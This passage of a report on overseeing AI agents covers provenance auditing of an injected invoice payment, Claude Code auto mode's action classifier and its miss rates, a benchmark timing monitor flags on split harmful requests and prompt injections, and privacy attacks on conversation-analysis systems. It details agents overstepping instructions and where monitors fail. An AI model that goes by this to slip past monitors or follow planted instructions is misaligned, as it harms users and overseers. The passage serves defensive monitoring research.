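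In the invented invoice run, the payment at step 9 is a boundary action. The account number came from an email and conflicts with the supplier list the agent opened at step 6. PAA could therefore block the payment using evidence that a backward slice leaves out. If the agent had never opened the list, nothing in the log would contradict the invoice, and the payment would probably go through. Liu, Han and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

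PAA was also tested only on recorded runs, so the tests did not measure whether an agent would recover after a block or try to cause the same harm another way. None of the attacks was designed to fool the auditor. The labels cover only injections, so the results don't measure how well PAA would stop an agent's own careless mistakes.

#### A cheaper check that reads less

Careless mistakes are the main target of the check that Anthropic built for Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it spends most of its effort on a minority of actions:

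1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check.
2. So do edits to files inside the project, because people can review and reverse them later.
3. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again with written reasoning.

The quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A wrong block usually takes little staff time, because the agent tries a safer route and the system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

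The check covers the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. This saves tokens and keeps planted instructions away from the monitor. But in the invoice run, the monitor would receive neither the invoice nor the supplier list, so it would have no reason to stop the payment. It would probably block the upload of the contact list, because its rules forbid sending data to a service the user never named.

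An outside test was much less favourable. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich gave the agent tasks such as cleaning up branches of code or cancelling a job, with some instructions vaguer than others. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others. Vague requests are harder to judge, and a harmful edit inside the project would never have reached the monitor, so neither set of figures is a reliable forecast for another company's agents.

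### The harm window

A monitor that interrupts agents also has to do so at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timing with a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

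In one run, a user splits a plan to steal passwords into small requests. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a flag therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a web search, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 artificial runs and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them. Some attacks split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and others were prompt injections. These are results for four monitors that used the model Gemma 4 26B, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

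| What the monitor does | Split requests: flagged | Flagged in the window | Injections: flagged | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each agent message by itself | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the run so far and judges the overall intent | 96% | 17% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |
| Reads the run so far and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
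| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged overall intent had the highest recall on split requests, but it flagged only one in six harmful runs at the right time. On injections, its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. The harmless runs in the injection test contained a planted instruction that the agent refused to follow, so a monitor that reacted to alarming text would flag them too.

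On split requests, nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work. An early flag is no problem for someone who reads the log the next day, but a monitor that stops agents would interrupt people before anything harmful had happened. What counts as too early is also debatable, since many people would welcome a warning at message 14, when the agent drafted the deceptive email. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

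The median window was ten messages for split requests but only two for injections, so a monitor that reports within 30 minutes, like the one OpenAI described in March, would usually be too late to stop an injection.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A single Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools. For split requests, an AI model also labelled the start of the window, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 runs that both labelled. Choosing the alarm threshold in advance, as a company would have to, lowered Gemma's timing scores on split requests by about 12 points.

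### Storage and privacy

Storing text is cheap. At about four characters per token, 100,000 logs of 30,000 tokens take up roughly 12 gigabytes. If a gigabyte costs two cents a month, storing them costs about 24 cents a month. Screenshots and copies of the agent's working environment take up far more space, but for text, the main drawback of keeping logs is the risk to the people described in them.

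One way to reduce that risk is to let reviewers see patterns instead of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot. It protects privacy in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users or conversations.
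3. A model writes a general description of each remaining group.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also find harms that don't show up in any single log. It revealed a network of accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Even an exhaustive review could have missed this if reviewers judged each log separately.

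Safety work puts some of this privacy at risk. To find and ban accounts responsible for misuse, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare harms, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it only finds patterns across many conversations.

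In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions sometimes produced misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. For example, a model asked what went wrong in each conversation will report a fault even where there is none. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) therefore advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable".

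Privacy researchers disagree about how safe this approach is. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio by adding conversations to its data. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from the published descriptions in up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. In an audit commissioned by Anthropic, a team at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the outside groups' data, but the team assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was taking place and the conversations would have to survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance.

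They argue for a formal guarantee instead. The usual one is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what is published. For any two archives $A$ and $B$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$, a method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(B) \in S) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it groups conversations and counts keywords, then writes its summaries from the keywords that remain. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's use of Urania on real data to study what people ask its image tools to do. *SHIP* (2026) compares five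 methods that offer the same kind of guarantee.

The guarantee keeps any one person's data from changing the results much, so auditors can't reliably use the results to detect a harm that occurred in only one person's runs. A company can use such a system to look for common problems, but it still needs the original logs, with strict limits on access, to investigate a rare one.

### Three ways to divide the budget

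The token costs of three possible budgets for the 100,000 runs are:

| Budget | What it pays for | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly exhaustive | Eight questions, rereading every log for each one | 24 billion |
| Mostly targeted | Tracing the causes of 200 complaints | 55 million |
| Layered | Boundary checks, eight questions using ledgers, a random sample of 3,000 runs and the same 200 investigations | 11 billion |

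The estimate for complaints uses SearchAuditor's 275,600 tokens per run. The layered estimate assumes three boundary checks per run and a monitor that makes one call per check. A method that makes several calls per check, such as PAA, would use more tokens.

**Mostly exhaustive** review is best when a missed harm is very expensive and people can still repair the damage after the run. Rereading a log for one question costs 3 cents, and a 1% false-positive rate adds 5 cents in staff time. With 60% recall, the review pays for itself if

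$$f \times 0.6 \times D > 0.08$$

For a harm that costs $500, this means the harm must occur in more than one run in 3,750. For one that costs $50,000, the threshold is one run in 375,000. Ledgers are cheaper to read, so rereading the full log makes sense mainly when a ledger would lose the evidence, as ledgers did with long command outputs and message contents. If the full log raises recall by 20 percentage points for a $500 harm, the extra reading is worthwhile when the harm occurs in more than about one run in 3,600.

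**Mostly targeted** review is the best choice when victims notice the harm quickly and the company can put it right. For example, if an agent that books meeting rooms makes a mistake, the people left without a room will complain, and someone can book another. Two hundred investigations would cost $55 in tokens and, at half an hour of staff time each, about $6,000 in wages. This budget is a poor choice for an agent with access to private files, because the people whose data it leaks may never find out. Targeted review also depends on complete logs, so a company that chooses this budget should not cut spending on logging.

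**Layered** review suits agents that can do both irreversible and unnoticed harm, such as the office agent in the invoice run. Boundary checks could stop a payment or an upload, ledgers make it easy to ask new questions later, and the sample might reveal something nobody has asked about.

The layers add less protection if they miss the same things. Suppose a boundary check misses 14% of cases of a certain harm and the ledger review misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, only 5.6% of cases escape both. But if the ledger review misses everything the boundary check missed, 14% escape. A company can reduce the overlap by using different models and giving them different evidence, such as tool calls for one and full tool results for the other.

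A layered budget also wastes money if one of its layers has nothing to check. For instance, if agents only draft documents that people approve before use, the company could drop the boundary checks and use about 4.9 billion tokens instead of 11 billion.
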